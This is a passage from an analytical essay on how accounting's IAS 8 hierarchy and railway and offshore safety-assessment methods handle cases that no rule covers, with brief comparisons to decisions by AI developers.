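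The IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Application of the IAS 8 hierarchy* (2011) gave an answer between the two. Managers must use judgement to apply every part of the other standard that bears on their problem. According to IAS Plus's notes of the meeting, the committee expected managers to consider the entire standard and then use only the parts they judged relevant. Under the IFRS Foundation's guide, it might be wrong to apply some requirements and leave out others that also relate to the transaction, but it might not be necessary to apply everything. The relevant parts can include disclosure requirements, a point the committee repeated in the gold loan decision.

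This makes selective borrowing harder to defend, because the bank needs a reason for each requirement it leaves out. It might be able to leave out a requirement about interest payments because its contract has none, but not simply because the requirement doesn't suit it. Still, managers decide which requirements apply, and the committee saw no need to clarify the standard further.

### A disputed tax deposit: back to the definition

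Suppose a company and a tax authority disagree about whether the company owes £10 million in tax. It is not an income tax, so the standard on income taxes does not apply. The company thinks it will probably win, but deposits the £10 million with the authority to avoid possible penalties. The authority must refund the money if the company wins, and keeps it as payment of the tax if the company loses. The sum is made up, but the other facts come from a request that the committee answered in January 2019.

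After paying, the company must decide whether it has a contingent asset or an ordinary one. A *contingent asset* is a possible asset whose existence depends on uncertain future events outside the company's control. If the company has one, IAS 37 applies, and it must record the £10 million as an expense unless a refund is virtually certain. An ordinary asset might fall outside every standard.

The closest candidate for an analogy was IAS 38, the standard on intangible assets, which defines an asset and gives tests for whether spending creates one. The guide says an accountant might reject it because it deals mainly with whether an asset is separable from a business's general goodwill, and with doubt about the probability or amount of future benefits. The deposit raises neither problem, since its amount is known and the only doubt is whether the company will get a refund. The comparison is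 based on the issues a standard addresses rather than on whether the two things look alike, and this is the closest the official examples come to a method for judging similarity.

The committee concluded that no standard dealt with a similar or related issue, so it fell back on the definition of an asset. Under the Conceptual Framework, an asset requires a right that has the potential to produce economic benefits, and paying off a debt counts as a benefit. If the company wins the dispute, it receives £10 million in cash. If it loses, it owes £10 million in tax and the deposit is used to pay it. Only the form of the benefit is uncertain, so the company has an asset rather than a possible asset.

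The board had revised its framework in 2018, and many existing standards were written under the previous version. The committee therefore tested the deposit against the definitions in both versions and got the same result. Testing both is sensible when the general concepts are changing, since a conclusion that holds under only one version would be weaker.

The committee then returned to the top of the hierarchy for the remaining questions, which were when to record the asset, at what value, and what to tell readers about it. Standards on other monetary assets may well address similar issues, and the guide suggests those on financial assets and income taxes. A company therefore applies the hierarchy to each issue separately, and may use the framework for one question about a transaction and an analogy for another.

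### Consistency, changes and disclosure

Paragraph 13 requires a company to apply its policies consistently to similar transactions, unless a standard requires or permits different policies for different categories. A bank therefore cannot use the financial rules for a gold loan this month and the inventory rules for an identical loan next month. If companies could choose a new treatment every year, the hierarchy would do little to constrain them.

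Paragraph 14 of IAS 8 allows a company to change an accounting policy only if a standard requires it or the new policy gives information that is reliable and more relevant. A company that changes by choice must explain why the new policy is better. It must also generally recalculate earlier years as if it had always used that policy, so readers can see how much of a rise in profit came from the change. If a company follows another standard-setter's rule and chooses to adopt an amendment to it, IAS 8 still treats the change as voluntary.

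Under paragraph 16, a company is not changing its accounting policy when it adopts one for a transaction that has not occurred before or that differs in substance from earlier ones. This is reasonable, because companies need to respond to new situations. But it also gives managers a motive to describe a familiar transaction as new, so a claim that a transaction is new needs as much scrutiny as a claim that it resembles an earlier one.

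IAS 8 bars companies from using hindsight when they correct past accounts. It defines an error as a failure to use, or a misuse of, reliable information that was available at the time and that the company could reasonably have been expected to obtain. A change in an estimate because of new information is not an error. In the standard's example, a company correcting its past estimate of what it owed staff for sick leave must ignore an unusually severe influenza season that came later. This test is close to asking what was knowable when a developer made a safety decision.

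The disclosure rules then bring some of the reasoning into the open:

- A company must disclose *material* information about its policies, meaning information that could reasonably influence readers' decisions. Paragraph 27C lists cases in which information about a material transaction is likely to qualify, and one is a policy that the company developed because no standard specifically applied.
- Under paragraph 27G, the company must disclose the judgements that had the most significant effect on the amounts in its accounts. Estimates have a separate rule.
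- Paragraph 27D favours an explanation of how the company applied the requirements to its own circumstances over standard wording copied from the rules.

Under paragraph 6D, a company cannot make up for an inappropriate accounting policy by disclosing it. If a bank accounts for gold loans inappropriately, describing the treatment honestly in a note does not fix the error. Without this rule, a company could choose the most convenient policy and leave readers to correct the figures.

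These paragraphs do not specifically require a company to list the standards it considered and rejected. A bank could disclose that it treats gold loans like financial instruments, and that this was a significant judgement, without explaining why it chose those rules over the ones on leases. Outsiders, including the auditor, would then have to rely on the company's internal papers to find out why.

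### The American version

American companies follow a similar order, but it ranks the sources after the first step less strictly. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) set it out in 2009 in Topic 105 of its codified rules (ASC 105). If the authoritative rules do not specify a treatment, a company must first consider the authoritative principles for "similar transactions or events" and only then turn to nonauthoritative sources.

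ASC 105 also contains a restriction that is not in paragraphs 10 to 12 of IAS 8. A company may not borrow a treatment if the rules that contain it prohibit its use for the transaction in question, or indicate that nobody should apply it by analogy. This partly resolves the difficulty with the levy, because a standard-setter that knows a treatment is a special compromise can stop companies from applying it elsewhere. The restriction works only if the standard-setter thought to include it in those rules. Under IAS 8, an accountant could reach the same result, but would have to argue that the treatment was not applicable.

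The nonauthoritative sources include widely recognised industry practice, FASB's own statements of concepts, international standards, textbooks and articles, listed as examples in no stated order. A company weighs them by how relevant they are to its circumstances, how specific they are, the standing of whoever issued them, and how widely others use them. For the tax deposit, an American company that found no similar rule could give a common industry practice more weight than the definition of an asset, but a company following IAS 8 could use the practice only if it did not conflict with that definition.

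The older American hierarchy was somewhat closer to IAS 8 on this point. It was part of the rules for auditors until FASB moved it into accounting standards, as IAS Plus' *FASB adopts a US GAAP hierarchy* (2008) reports. The old text, which the American audit regulator PCAOB still publishes, allowed a company to account for a new kind of deal on the basis of its substance, by treating it like an analogous one. It also described FASB's concepts as normally more influential than other literature of the same rank. ASC 105 has no such statement. The current American approach gives companies more flexibility when a general concept is too vague to help, but it also gives common practice the same rank as the principles that might show the practice to be wrong.

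### A version for a field with few standards

In June 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), a sister body of the IASB within the IFRS Foundation, published IFRS S1, a standard on how companies report risks and opportunities related to sustainability. At that time the ISSB had written specific requirements only for climate, so a company worried about water shortages or labour disputes had no specific standard to follow. Its position was closer to that of an AI developer than to that of a bank with an unusual loan.

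The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S1* explains that the board modelled its draft on IAS 8. If no ISSB standard specifically applies to a risk, the company uses judgement to find information that is relevant to readers and represents the risk faithfully. It must consider the measures in the SASB Standards, an older body of guidance for 77 industries. It may also consider other sources, including what companies in the same industry or region disclose, if these sources do not conflict with the ISSB's standards.

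The draft would have required companies to consider a much longer list. Respondents objected to the burden on companies and on those who check their reports, and some asked what "consider" meant in practice. The board responded by limiting this requirement to the SASB Standards. It also clarified that companies must consider the standards through some systematic process but need not apply them, and admitted that reports would be more comparable if companies had to apply them.

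Industry practice carries more weight here than under IAS 8. In an example from the IFRS Foundation's 2025 guidance, a company may use its competitors' measure if it finds that measure more informative than the SASB one. This is defensible where the source a company must consult is only guidance, but the company's reason for preferring its competitors' practice then matters more.

The ISSB also limited some sources to one part of a judgement. A company may use the GRI Standards and the European sustainability standards to decide what to disclose about a risk it has already identified, but not to decide which risks to report. The ISSB set this limit because both sets of standards serve a wider audience than investors.

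IFRS S1 requires more disclosure than IAS 8. A company must identify the specific standards, industry practice and other guidance that it applied. Its choice of sources can be one of the significant judgements it has to explain, and the ISSB adds that the company might need to disclose which sources it considered but did not apply.

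## Does the accounting procedure lead to consistent and unbiased judgements?

If the hierarchy in IAS 8 works well, two companies with the same transaction should report it similarly, and neither should be able to choose a treatment just to raise its reported profit. The record since 2005 suggests that the procedure narrows the choice of treatments but often leaves more than one, and that whether managers choose without bias depends heavily on their incentives and on who checks their work.

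### Emission allowances

Since January 2005, the EU's Emissions Trading System has required power stations, steelworks and other large emitters to hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Companies can trade allowances, and governments at first gave many away. An allowance resembles several things that already had accounting rules. Like a patent, it has no physical form. A company may hold it for sale, like goods in a warehouse. If a government gives it away, it is also a kind of government grant.

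The committee that interprets the IASB's standards tried to settle the matter early. IAS Plus' *Emission rights* dates the committee's draft to May 2003 and its final interpretation, IFRIC 3, to December 2004. Under IFRIC 3, a company recorded free allowances as intangible assets at their market value. It recorded the same amount as deferred income and recognised it gradually. As the company emitted carbon dioxide, it also recorded a growing liability, normally measured at the current market price of the allowances it would have to hand over.

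Suppose a steelmaker receives 100,000 free allowances when the price is €20, then emits 100,000 tonnes while the price rises to €30. It has all the allowances it needs, so it will pay nothing. But under IFRIC 3, the allowances could stay on its books at €2 million while its liability for the emissions grew to €3 million. Even after counting the free allowances as €2 million of income, it would report a loss of €1 million, which would reverse only when it handed them over. If it revalued the allowances to €3 million, the gain would go straight to equity, so the loss would still reduce its profit.

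EFRAG, which advises the European Commission on accounting standards, objected to both mismatches and in May 2005 advised the Commission not to adopt the interpretation (IAS Plus, *EFRAG recommends that the EC not endorse IFRIC 3*, 2005). The employers' federation UNICE had already supported that position in its March letter to EFRAG. The committee looked for a fix, and IAS Plus describes a proposed amendment that would have put the gains and losses in the same place. Their timing would still have differed, because a company has its allowances at the start of the year and builds up the liability over the following months. In June the IASB voted to withdraw IFRIC 3, with twelve votes in favour, one against and one abstention, according to observers' notes published by IAS Plus.

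The accounting firm PwC and the emissions traders' association IETA argue in *Trouble-Entry Accounting* (2007) that IFRIC 3 complied fully with the standards of the time. If so, the committee applied the right rules correctly and still produced a result that many people thought misleading. *Emissions Trading Schemes under IFRS* (2011) concludes from the later debate that, under the existing standards, companies could not both give a fair view of their assets and avoid artificial shifts in income. Any procedure that relies on existing rules will reproduce the faults in those rules.

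Three surveys show what large emitters did next. PwC and IETA questioned 26 organisations. *Accounting for Carbon* (Lovell, Sales de Aguiar and colleagues, 2010) draws on the 2008 accounts of 26 of the largest emitters and interviews with accountants at five of them. PwC's *Emissions trading systems* (2021) repeats the PwC and IETA survey, with 22 companies in the main analysis.

| Survey | Free allowances recorded as intangible assets | Most common way to measure the duty to hand over allowances |
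|---|---|---|
| PwC and IETA, 2007 | 65% of those who answered | Book value of allowances held, plus market price for any shortfall (47%) |
| Lovell and colleagues, 2008 accounts | 42%, with 27% disclosing nothing | The same method (58%) |
| PwC, 2020–21 | 50% | The same method, tied with recording nothing unless there is a shortfall (27% each) |

The 2007 survey found six main approaches, or fifteen after counting differences in where the items appeared on the balance sheet. About 5% of respondents still followed IFRIC 3, which had been withdrawn but remained acceptable. The 2021 report lists only four methods, but this is weak evidence of convergence because the samples were small and companies in the later survey still measured their obligation in five ways.

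The differences affect figures that investors use. *Clearing the smog* (2024), a statement by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, explains that companies report purchases of allowances under operating cash flows if they treat the allowances as inventory, and under investing cash flows if they treat them as intangible assets. Lovell and colleagues concluded that in most cases readers could not directly compare the accounts of large emitters.

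Some variety was legitimate, since traders and power stations hold allowances for different purposes. But PwC and IETA also found companies that classified allowances as intangible assets and then included gains from revaluing them in profit, which the standard on intangible assets forbids.

The IASB began a new project after the withdrawal, suspended it, and started another in 2015, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Emissions trading schemes*. In October 2024 that project was still on the board's reserve list. ESMA asked for the project to have priority. It did not prescribe a method itself, but told companies to apply their chosen policy consistently and explain it.

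### Crypto-assets

The standards on inventories and intangible assets were also the main candidates when companies began to hold cryptocurrencies. This time the IFRS Interpretations Committee gave an answer, concluding in June 2019 that the inventory standard covers cryptocurrencies held for sale in the ordinary course of business and that the intangible assets standard covers other holdings. Companies therefore had a standard to apply and did not need to classify their holdings by analogy.

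The committee did this through an *agenda decision*, a published explanation of why it will not propose a change to the standards. These decisions often explain how the existing standards apply. They cannot add requirements, but a company may have to change its policy in response to one. The committee can also develop a formal interpretation, as it did with IFRIC 3, or decline to choose between treatments, as it did with gold loans.

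Uniform classification did not make the accounts especially informative. A company that holds bitcoin as an investment and measures it at cost reports a loss if the price falls below what it paid, but no gain if the price doubles. In 2023 FASB instead required American companies to measure many crypto-assets at market value and include the changes in profit.

### Why mineral exploration is exempt

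Oil and mining companies spend heavily looking for deposits that may not exist. Some record most of this spending as an asset until they know the result, while others treat much of it as an expense straight away. In December 2004 the IASB issued IFRS 6, its standard on exploration, which exempts companies from paragraphs 11 and 12 of IAS 8 when they choose how to recognise and measure exploration assets. Their accounting must still provide relevant and reliable information, as paragraph 10 requires, but they need not work through analogies and the framework when choosing a policy.

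The board had not completed a full review of the industry's accounting, and many companies were about to adopt international standards for the first time. Without the exemption, some might have had to change their established methods to satisfy the hierarchy, then change them again after the review.

This was a reasonable way to avoid disruption, but it shows that the hierarchy can be expensive to apply where an industry has several entrenched customs and the general concepts do not clearly support one of them. It also reversed the usual order, since companies could largely continue with industry practice. The arrangement was meant to allow limited improvements before a fuller review, but it was still in force twenty years later.

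### Do loose standards restrain managers?

A procedure that relies on judgement might give managers more room to favour themselves. Researchers have tested the related question of whether people report more aggressively under a precise standard or a loose one. Many of their studies use lease accounting. Under the old rules, a company had to put some leases on its balance sheet as debt and could keep others off it. The American standard required a lease to go on the balance sheet if it ran for at least 75% of the asset's useful life, while the international standard set the threshold at "the major part" of that life.

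*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments with chief financial officers. Those who applied the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively and agreed with one another more. A strong audit committee, the part of a board that oversees the accounts, restrained officers only under the more precise standard. Tsakumis explains in UDaily's *Helping prevent the next Enron* that less precise standards made the officers worry more about regulators and lawsuits. A manager who relies on "the major part" has to defend the judgement itself, and can't simply point to a rule and a figure just under 75%.

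Other experiments had similar results. *Effects of the type of accounting standards* (Kang and Lin, 2011) found that 96 accounting students with a motive to choose aggressively did so more under precise rules. Peytcheva (2018) asked people to classify a picture as a duck or a rabbit, and paid them in a way that favoured the rabbit. Fewer people chose the profitable answer under loose guidelines when the picture was ambiguous, but the type of guideline made no difference when it was clear.

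A later partial replication makes the result look less general. Hunter, Rose and colleagues, in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*, gave a lease case to 135 experienced preparers of accounts, 59 from the United States and 76 from Bangladesh. The fictitious company was just short of its profit forecast and could reach it by keeping the lease off the balance sheet. Half the participants were told that executives received shares they could sell at any time, and the other half that executives had to hold them for at least five years. Participants rated their decision from 1 (definitely keep the lease off) to 10 (definitely put it on).

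With short-term incentives, the average was 6.93 under the loose standard and 5.60 under the precise one, in line with the earlier work. With long-term incentives, the average was lower under the loose standard (5.09) than under the precise one (6.39). Averaged over both kinds of incentive, precision made almost no difference. The reversal was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but a simple calculation from the published figures suggests that neither gap would be significant alone. The study is therefore better evidence that incentives matter than that either kind of standard is safer.

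Real accounts also give less support to loose standards than the early experiments did. *The standard-setters' toolkit* (Henderson and O'Brien, 2017) examined leases at retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, over a period when two of the countries switched to international standards. It found that neither removing numerical thresholds nor explicitly requiring companies to apply a principle materially increased the number of leases treated as debt.

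Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) may explain why changing the type of standard achieves so little. They surveyed 253 auditors at one large firm, who described 515 attempts by managers to manipulate earnings. Managers tended to design transactions to fit just inside the rules where standards were precise, and to rely on favourable judgements where they were not. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers matched their method to the standard in this way. The sample includes only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, so it cannot show how common manipulation was.

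Most cases that reach the lower steps of IAS 8 are of the imprecise kind, which suggests that auditors may find it hardest to resist managers where the hierarchy applies. A similar worry follows from a theoretical model by Gao, Sapra and Xue, described in Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting*, in which principles work better when the evidence about a transaction is strong enough, and rules protect better against manipulation when it is weak.

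### A written framework for auditors

*Do auditor judgment frameworks help in constraining aggressive reporting?* (Backof, Bamber and Carpenter, 2016) tested whether a structured way of thinking helps managers and partners at the four largest accounting firms stand up to clients. In one framework, based on advice to the American securities regulator, auditors critically evaluate the pros and cons of alternative accounting methods. Using this framework helped them restrain aggressive reporting.

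Another version added steps that led auditors to think about the issue in increasingly abstract terms. Backof and colleagues found that the combination shifted auditors' attention from the client's wishes to the substance of the transaction, and made them even more restrained under both precise and loose standards.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to write a procedure for judgement, but IAS 8 contains only part of what the experiment tested. It does not require managers to compare the treatments that its sources support. The experiment also tested auditors reviewing someone else's choice, whereas managers with a bonus at stake may use the same framework to build a better case for the answer they want.

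### What holds accountants' judgements together

Much of the consistency in accounting comes from people who review managers' judgements, and auditors are usually the first outsiders to do so. The accountants Lovell and colleagues interviewed relied on their auditors for advice about emission allowances, and some audit firms had published their own guidance. This probably reduced the number of odd treatments, but it could not produce a common answer unless the firms agreed.

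Regulators can review judgements across many firms. Staff at the American securities regulator, the SEC, write to companies with questions about their accounts and later publish the letters and replies. Another company with a similar transaction can then see which explanations satisfied the regulator and which led to more questions. European regulators also review accounts, and ESMA drew on their work when it described how companies treat allowances.

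Regulators may also press a company to restate its accounts, which means correcting figures it has already published. That prospect gives managers a reason to take the hierarchy seriously. However, a restatement requires an error, and companies can defend several treatments of emission allowances under the existing standards. The threat of restatement is therefore weakest where a gap in the rules leaves the most room for choice.

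The strength of enforcement may matter as much as the wording of the rules. Accounting Today's *Earnings management just as bad under IFRS as US GAAP* reports on a 2015 study in which companies using American rules were less willing to manipulate their accounting than those using IFRS. Peters, a co-author of the study, attributed this partly to the American rules allowing less discretion, but also to tougher regulation and a greater risk of lawsuits. The same companies relied more on changing their actual operations to reach a profit target, so stricter control of the accounts shifted some of the manipulation to operations.

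Outside pressure can also lead companies to find mistakes they have repeated for the sake of consistency. Khrakovsky (2025) found that after FASB issued new standards on revenue and leases, companies disclosed more errors and updated more of their old policies on those topics, even before the new standards took effect. Because IAS 8 requires consistency, a company that chose a poor policy in its first year may have little reason to review it without such pressure.

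Comparing crypto-assets with emission allowances gives a rough test of how much the order of sources contributes to consistency. Companies applied IAS 8 to both, and the same two standards were the leading candidates. Classification became largely settled for cryptocurrencies because a committee published an answer that lasted. The committee's answer on allowances did not last and nobody replaced it, so their classification remained unsettled. The comparison is only suggestive because the assets differ in other ways, most obviously because an allowance comes with a duty to hand it over.

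Ranking the sources still has benefits that committees and regulators cannot provide alone. It limits appeals to industry practice, and it lets a critic ask a specific question, such as why a bank rejected the rules on leases, instead of arguing about whether its accounts seem fair. The experiments did not test these benefits, which follow from how the procedure works. They compared precise standards with loose ones, or auditors with and without a framework. None compared accountants given a ranked list of sources with accountants given the same sources unranked.

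## How do railways, offshore operators and aircraft makers approve designs that no rule covers?

The main objection to borrowing a procedure from accounting is that accountants can correct their mistakes. If a bank wrongly leaves borrowed gold off its balance sheet, it can publish corrected figures the next year. Investors who relied on the old figures may have lost money, but the error did not affect the gold itself. A wrong safety decision can lead to events that can't be reversed. A railway can replace a faulty signal after a collision but can't undo the collision, and an AI developer can't recall model parameters it has published.

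Engineers also have more options than accountants. By the time an accountant considers a gold loan, the bank has usually made it, and the accountant has to record it somehow. An engineer who cannot show that a new design is safe can delay it, add a safeguard or refuse to build it. A safety procedure therefore has to cover when to do each of these, which IAS 8 did not need to do. Railways, offshore oil and gas companies and aircraft makers all have written methods for this.

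### Railways: which changes need a full assessment

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) applies to anyone who changes a railway's equipment, operations or organisation in a way that could affect safety. It calls them the *proposer*, who may be a train operator, a track owner or a manufacturer. Unless national rules already define which changes are significant, the proposer decides by expert judgement, using six criteria:

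- *Failure consequence*: the credible worst case if the system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it.
- *Novelty*: what is new to the railway sector, and what is new to the organisation making the change.
- *Complexity* of the change.
- *Monitoring*: whether the proposer would be unable to monitor the change throughout its life and intervene.
- *Reversibility*: whether the proposer would be unable to return to the previous system.
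- *Additionality*: the combined effect of this change and recent ones that the proposer did not consider significant.

The monitoring and reversibility criteria address the accounting objection, because a change that nobody can monitor or reverse is more likely to need a full assessment. The additionality criterion stops a company from avoiding that assessment by splitting a large change into small ones. This criterion would also suit AI developers that compare each model only with the previous one.

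The regulation does not score the criteria or set a threshold, so two proposers could disagree about whether the same change is significant. A proposer that decides a change is not significant must keep documents justifying that decision. SaRS (2021), a British society for safety and reliability engineers, adds that the proposer must still identify and control the risks of such a change, and may have to revise its decision as it learns more about the design. If the change is significant, the full process applies and an independent assessor reviews it.

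### Three routes to an acceptable risk

In the full process, the proposer lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard and shows that the risk from each is acceptable. It can do this by one or more of three routes:

1. *Code of practice.* The proposer follows written rules that control the hazard. The rules must be relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the railway field, or else the proposer must justify them to the assessor.
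2. *Reference system.* The proposer compares the new system with a similar one already in use.
3. *Explicit risk estimation.* The proposer estimates how often the hazard would cause harm and how severe the harm would be, then compares the result with a criterion based on EU or national law.

The second route resembles an accountant's analogy, except that the proposer compares its design with a working system and not with a rule. Unlike IAS 8, the regulation also has a test of similarity, with four conditions for a reference system:

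- It has already proved in use to have an acceptable level of safety, and would still qualify for approval in the country concerned.
- It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
- It operates under similar conditions.
- Its physical environment is similar.

The first condition requires more than a long record of safe use. A proposer can't use an old level crossing as a reference if the authorities would no longer approve its design, even if its record is excellent.

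The regulation also covers differences between a new system and its reference system. Suppose a manufacturer bases a new train door on an existing one but replaces the compressed-air mechanism with an electric motor. The old door's record can support the parts that the two designs share. For the motor, the manufacturer must show at least the same level of safety, using another reference system or one of the other two routes. If it cannot, it must add safety measures. A proposer that departs from a code of practice has a similar duty.

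Explicit estimation has numerical targets for how often technical systems may fail. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and kills several, the target is at most one failure in a billion operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the target is at most one in 10 million hours. A proposer that meets the relevant target does not have to reduce the risk further if it also meets the regulation's conditions on quality and safe integration.

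If 10,000 trains each ran for 5,000 hours a year and carried one such device, the fleet would have one dangerous failure about every 20 years at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, compared with five a year at 10⁻⁷.

Testing alone can rarely confirm a rate this low. Even if a device never failed, it would have to run for about three billion hours before an engineer could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 10⁻⁹ per hour. The regulation therefore also requires the proposer to use recognised quality processes to control *systematic faults*, which are built-in errors that cause the same failure whenever certain conditions recur. The targets apply to electrical, electronic and programmable systems, but not to purely mechanical ones or to a whole railway. The definition of a technical system also excludes its human operators.

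### Are the three routes ranked?

Sources differ on whether the three methods are ranked. Risktec, a safety consultancy, wrote in its autumn 2014 newsletter that proposers use them in a "prescribed order of priority", with codes first, reference systems second and estimation last. A table from the National Academies Press joins the methods with "and/or" and does not rank them.

The text of the regulation mostly supports the second description. It makes the proposer responsible for choosing the route and tells the assessor not to impose one. It does not rank codes above reference systems. However, the proposer must consider whether codes or reference systems cover its hazards, and must explicitly estimate the risk from any hazard that neither covers. It does not have to estimate a risk that one of them has already shown to be acceptable. A proposer may also choose estimation first, and the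 regulation notes that people often use estimation for complex or innovative changes.

Risktec's order may still be sensible, because using a recognised code saves the most work. The order also matters less than it does in IAS 8, where accountants can get opposite answers from two sources and need to know which one to follow. On a railway, the risk must be acceptable whichever route the proposer uses, so the proposer gains less by switching routes. The proposer must also keep a *hazard record* that links each hazard to the route used, which makes it easier for an outsider to question the choice.

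Britain has kept the method since leaving the EU, and RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* made no material changes when it was updated for the new legal framework. The EU's version may change, because *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025) began the EU railway agency's preparations for a review.

### Offshore: how uncertainty changes the method

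The railway regulation requires estimates accurate enough to support a decision, but offers little help if nobody can produce them. *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), from the British trade body Oil & Gas UK, gives offshore companies more detailed advice about this for decisions about major accidents. The guidance is voluntary but builds on a legal duty to reduce risks until they are *as low as reasonably practicable*. Under that duty, a company may reject a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it requires would be "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction in risk. The guidance also puts the upper limit on the risk to any individual at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public.

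The guidance distinguishes three types of decision, although it treats them as points on a continuous scale.

| Type | Activity | Uncertainty | Usual basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Familiar, with well-defined good practice | Minimal | Good practice |
| B | New to the organisation or area, or good practice is unclear | Some | Good practice and an engineering risk assessment |
| C | New and unproven, or a first use | Significant, and experts may disagree | Good practice, a detailed risk assessment and a precautionary approach |

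A decision also moves towards type C if business partners, pressure groups or the national media are likely to object. This factor is harder to defend than the others, because publicity does not make a design more likely to fail. According to the guidance, companies normally take other people's values into account when a decision is complex or uncertain. That is a fair reason to take more care over a controversial decision, but a dangerous decision should not get less care because nobody has noticed it.

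Good practice is a minimum for all three types, whereas IAS 8 makes industry practice optional and ranks it last. The guidance defines good practice as what competent organisations do to manage well-understood hazards. A company must follow it or do something at least as effective, and can't use a risk calculation to justify doing less.

The same reasoning rules out what the industry calls *reverse ALARP*. The operator of a platform with two years left to run might argue that repairing a broken safeguard costs too much for the short time it will be useful. The guidance rejects this argument because the safeguard was worth installing, which makes repairing it good practice unless the original reason for it has changed, for example because the hazard has gone. If a similar rule had applied to Anthropic's extra protections for Claude Opus 4, the company could not have used their expense to justify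 removing them, and would have had to show, for example, that the danger was absent.

### When precaution takes over

A *precautionary approach* replaces uncertain estimates with cautious assumptions, so the company is more likely to adopt a safeguard. The guidance recommends it when an assessment is insufficient, inconclusive or uncertain even after the company has used all the available evidence. The amount of caution should match the uncertainty and the possible harm.

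Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets two conditions for the strongest form of precaution. First, evidence or a plausible causal explanation must give good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote. Second, the likelihood and consequences must be too uncertain for anyone to evaluate with enough confidence to continue the assessment. When both conditions are met, safety takes precedence over cost, and a company may have to pay for a measure even if its cost looks grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

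The first condition keeps precaution from blocking everything. A company should consider the worst case that could really happen, but not a hypothetical danger for which there is no evidence. This is hard to judge for new technology, since there may be little evidence of a danger only because nobody has looked for it.

Under the guidance, a company should also re-examine the assumptions and data behind two methods of analysis when they disagree, and ask whether the methods themselves are suitable. It should not combine the results by weighting them, which is a change from the 1999 edition. If significant uncertainty remains, it should take precautions.

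A made-up example shows why averaging fails. One fire model predicts that flames will stop 20 metres short of the lifeboats, and another predicts that they will reach 20 metres past them. The average puts the edge of the fire at the lifeboats, which neither model predicts. The engineers should instead ask why the models differ. If one assumes that a valve closes and the other that it sticks open, they should find out whether the valve would close. Asking the same question might have helped OpenAI when its testers and its users disagreed about GPT-4o.

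The trade body's successor, OEUK, now publishes *Guidance on Risk-Related Decision Making*. The current edition, Issue 3.1, also has a three-tiered approach and includes tools for documenting key judgements.

### A valve on the seabed

In one worked example from the 2014 guidance, a company wants to connect a new well to an existing platform through an 8-kilometre pipeline. The platform contains living quarters as well as processing equipment. If the pipe broke near the platform, a *subsea isolation valve* could cut off the flow from the seabed. The company has no general policy of installing these valves, so it must decide whether this pipeline needs one.

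1. *Is the risk within the upper limit?* A worker on the platform already has a 3 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. Without the valve, the pipeline adds 0.4 in 10,000. The total of 3.4 in 10,000 is about a third of the limit for workers, so the company may leave out the valve only if it can show that installing it is not reasonably practicable.
2. *Does good practice settle it?* It does not. Some comparable North Sea pipelines have valves and others do not.
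3. *Is precaution necessary?* The company thinks not. The well contains very little oil, so a leak would cause little pollution, and the platform already has a similar pipe without a valve.
4. *What could happen?* An analysis of the consequences finds that flames from a broken pipe could at first reach the underside of the workers' refuge and the nearby lifeboats.
5. *Is the valve worth its cost?* The company estimates the risk in more detail, using past failure rates and allowing for valves at the well that it could close quickly. It compares the benefit with the cost over the pipeline's life and concludes that it should install the valve.

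This is a type B decision. The company also fits a spare *actuator*, the part that moves the valve, because replacing a failed one would be expensive.

The company could easily have cited the existing pipe, which had no valve, as a precedent for leaving out the new valve. It used the pipe only to argue that precaution was unnecessary, and the detailed analysis still favoured the valve. The example omits the cost figures, so a reader can't check how close the decision was. Unlike IAS 8, the guidance specifically calls for companies to record why they rejected some options as well as why they chose others.

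### A platform that shut down

Another example in the guidance is a type C decision. An operator found corrosion and loose supports on the *caissons*, large vertical pipes, under a gas platform. One caisson hung directly above the pipeline that carried gas away. If it fell and broke the pipeline, gas could surround the whole platform. About 76 people normally worked there, but the operator was planning to bring in a floating hotel for maintenance, which would raise the number to 300.

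The operator had almost no inspection data for the parts that worried it most. It did know that two of its twelve caissons had failed in 20 years, so it calculated a range of risks:

- *Chance that the caisson would fail in a year.* Spreading the two failures over all 20 years gives 0.83%. Assuming that failures had become possible only in the last three years, because of ageing, gives 5.6%.
- *Chance that a falling caisson would hit the pipeline.* The standard method gave 17%. That method assumes that an object can enter the water at any angle, whereas this one was already hanging straight above the pipeline, so the upper estimate was 100%.
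- *Chance that the gas would ignite.* If the pipeline's own isolation valve failed, this was between 10% and 100%. Nobody could test whether the valve worked.

Workers spent about 40% of their time offshore, and the operator assumed that a fire while the valve was broken would kill everyone on board. Multiplying the most optimistic figures gives each worker about a 0.006% chance of dying this way in a year, well below the 0.1% limit. The most pessimistic figures give about 2.2%, more than twenty times the limit. The operator judged the risk very likely to be intolerable and shut down the platform.

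The company then worked out conditions for restarting. It would inspect the caisson as far as practicable, fit a restraint to catch it if it failed, check both often, and remove the caisson as soon as possible. It assumed that the inspection and the restraint each had a 10% chance of failing. If those failures were independent, the two measures together would reduce the risk a hundredfold. Even then, with the floating hotel alongside and the isolation valve broken, the risk of many deaths would exceed the level at which the company required a report to senior managers. It therefore had to find out more about the valve before going ahead with the maintenance as planned.

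These conditions are much easier to check than OpenAI's promise in September 2026 to resume training once it was "confident" in additional safeguards. An outsider could inspect the restraint and dispute the 10% figures. But the calculation depends on independence, and a careless inspector might miss faults in both the restraint and the caisson.

### Aviation: the regulator writes the missing rule

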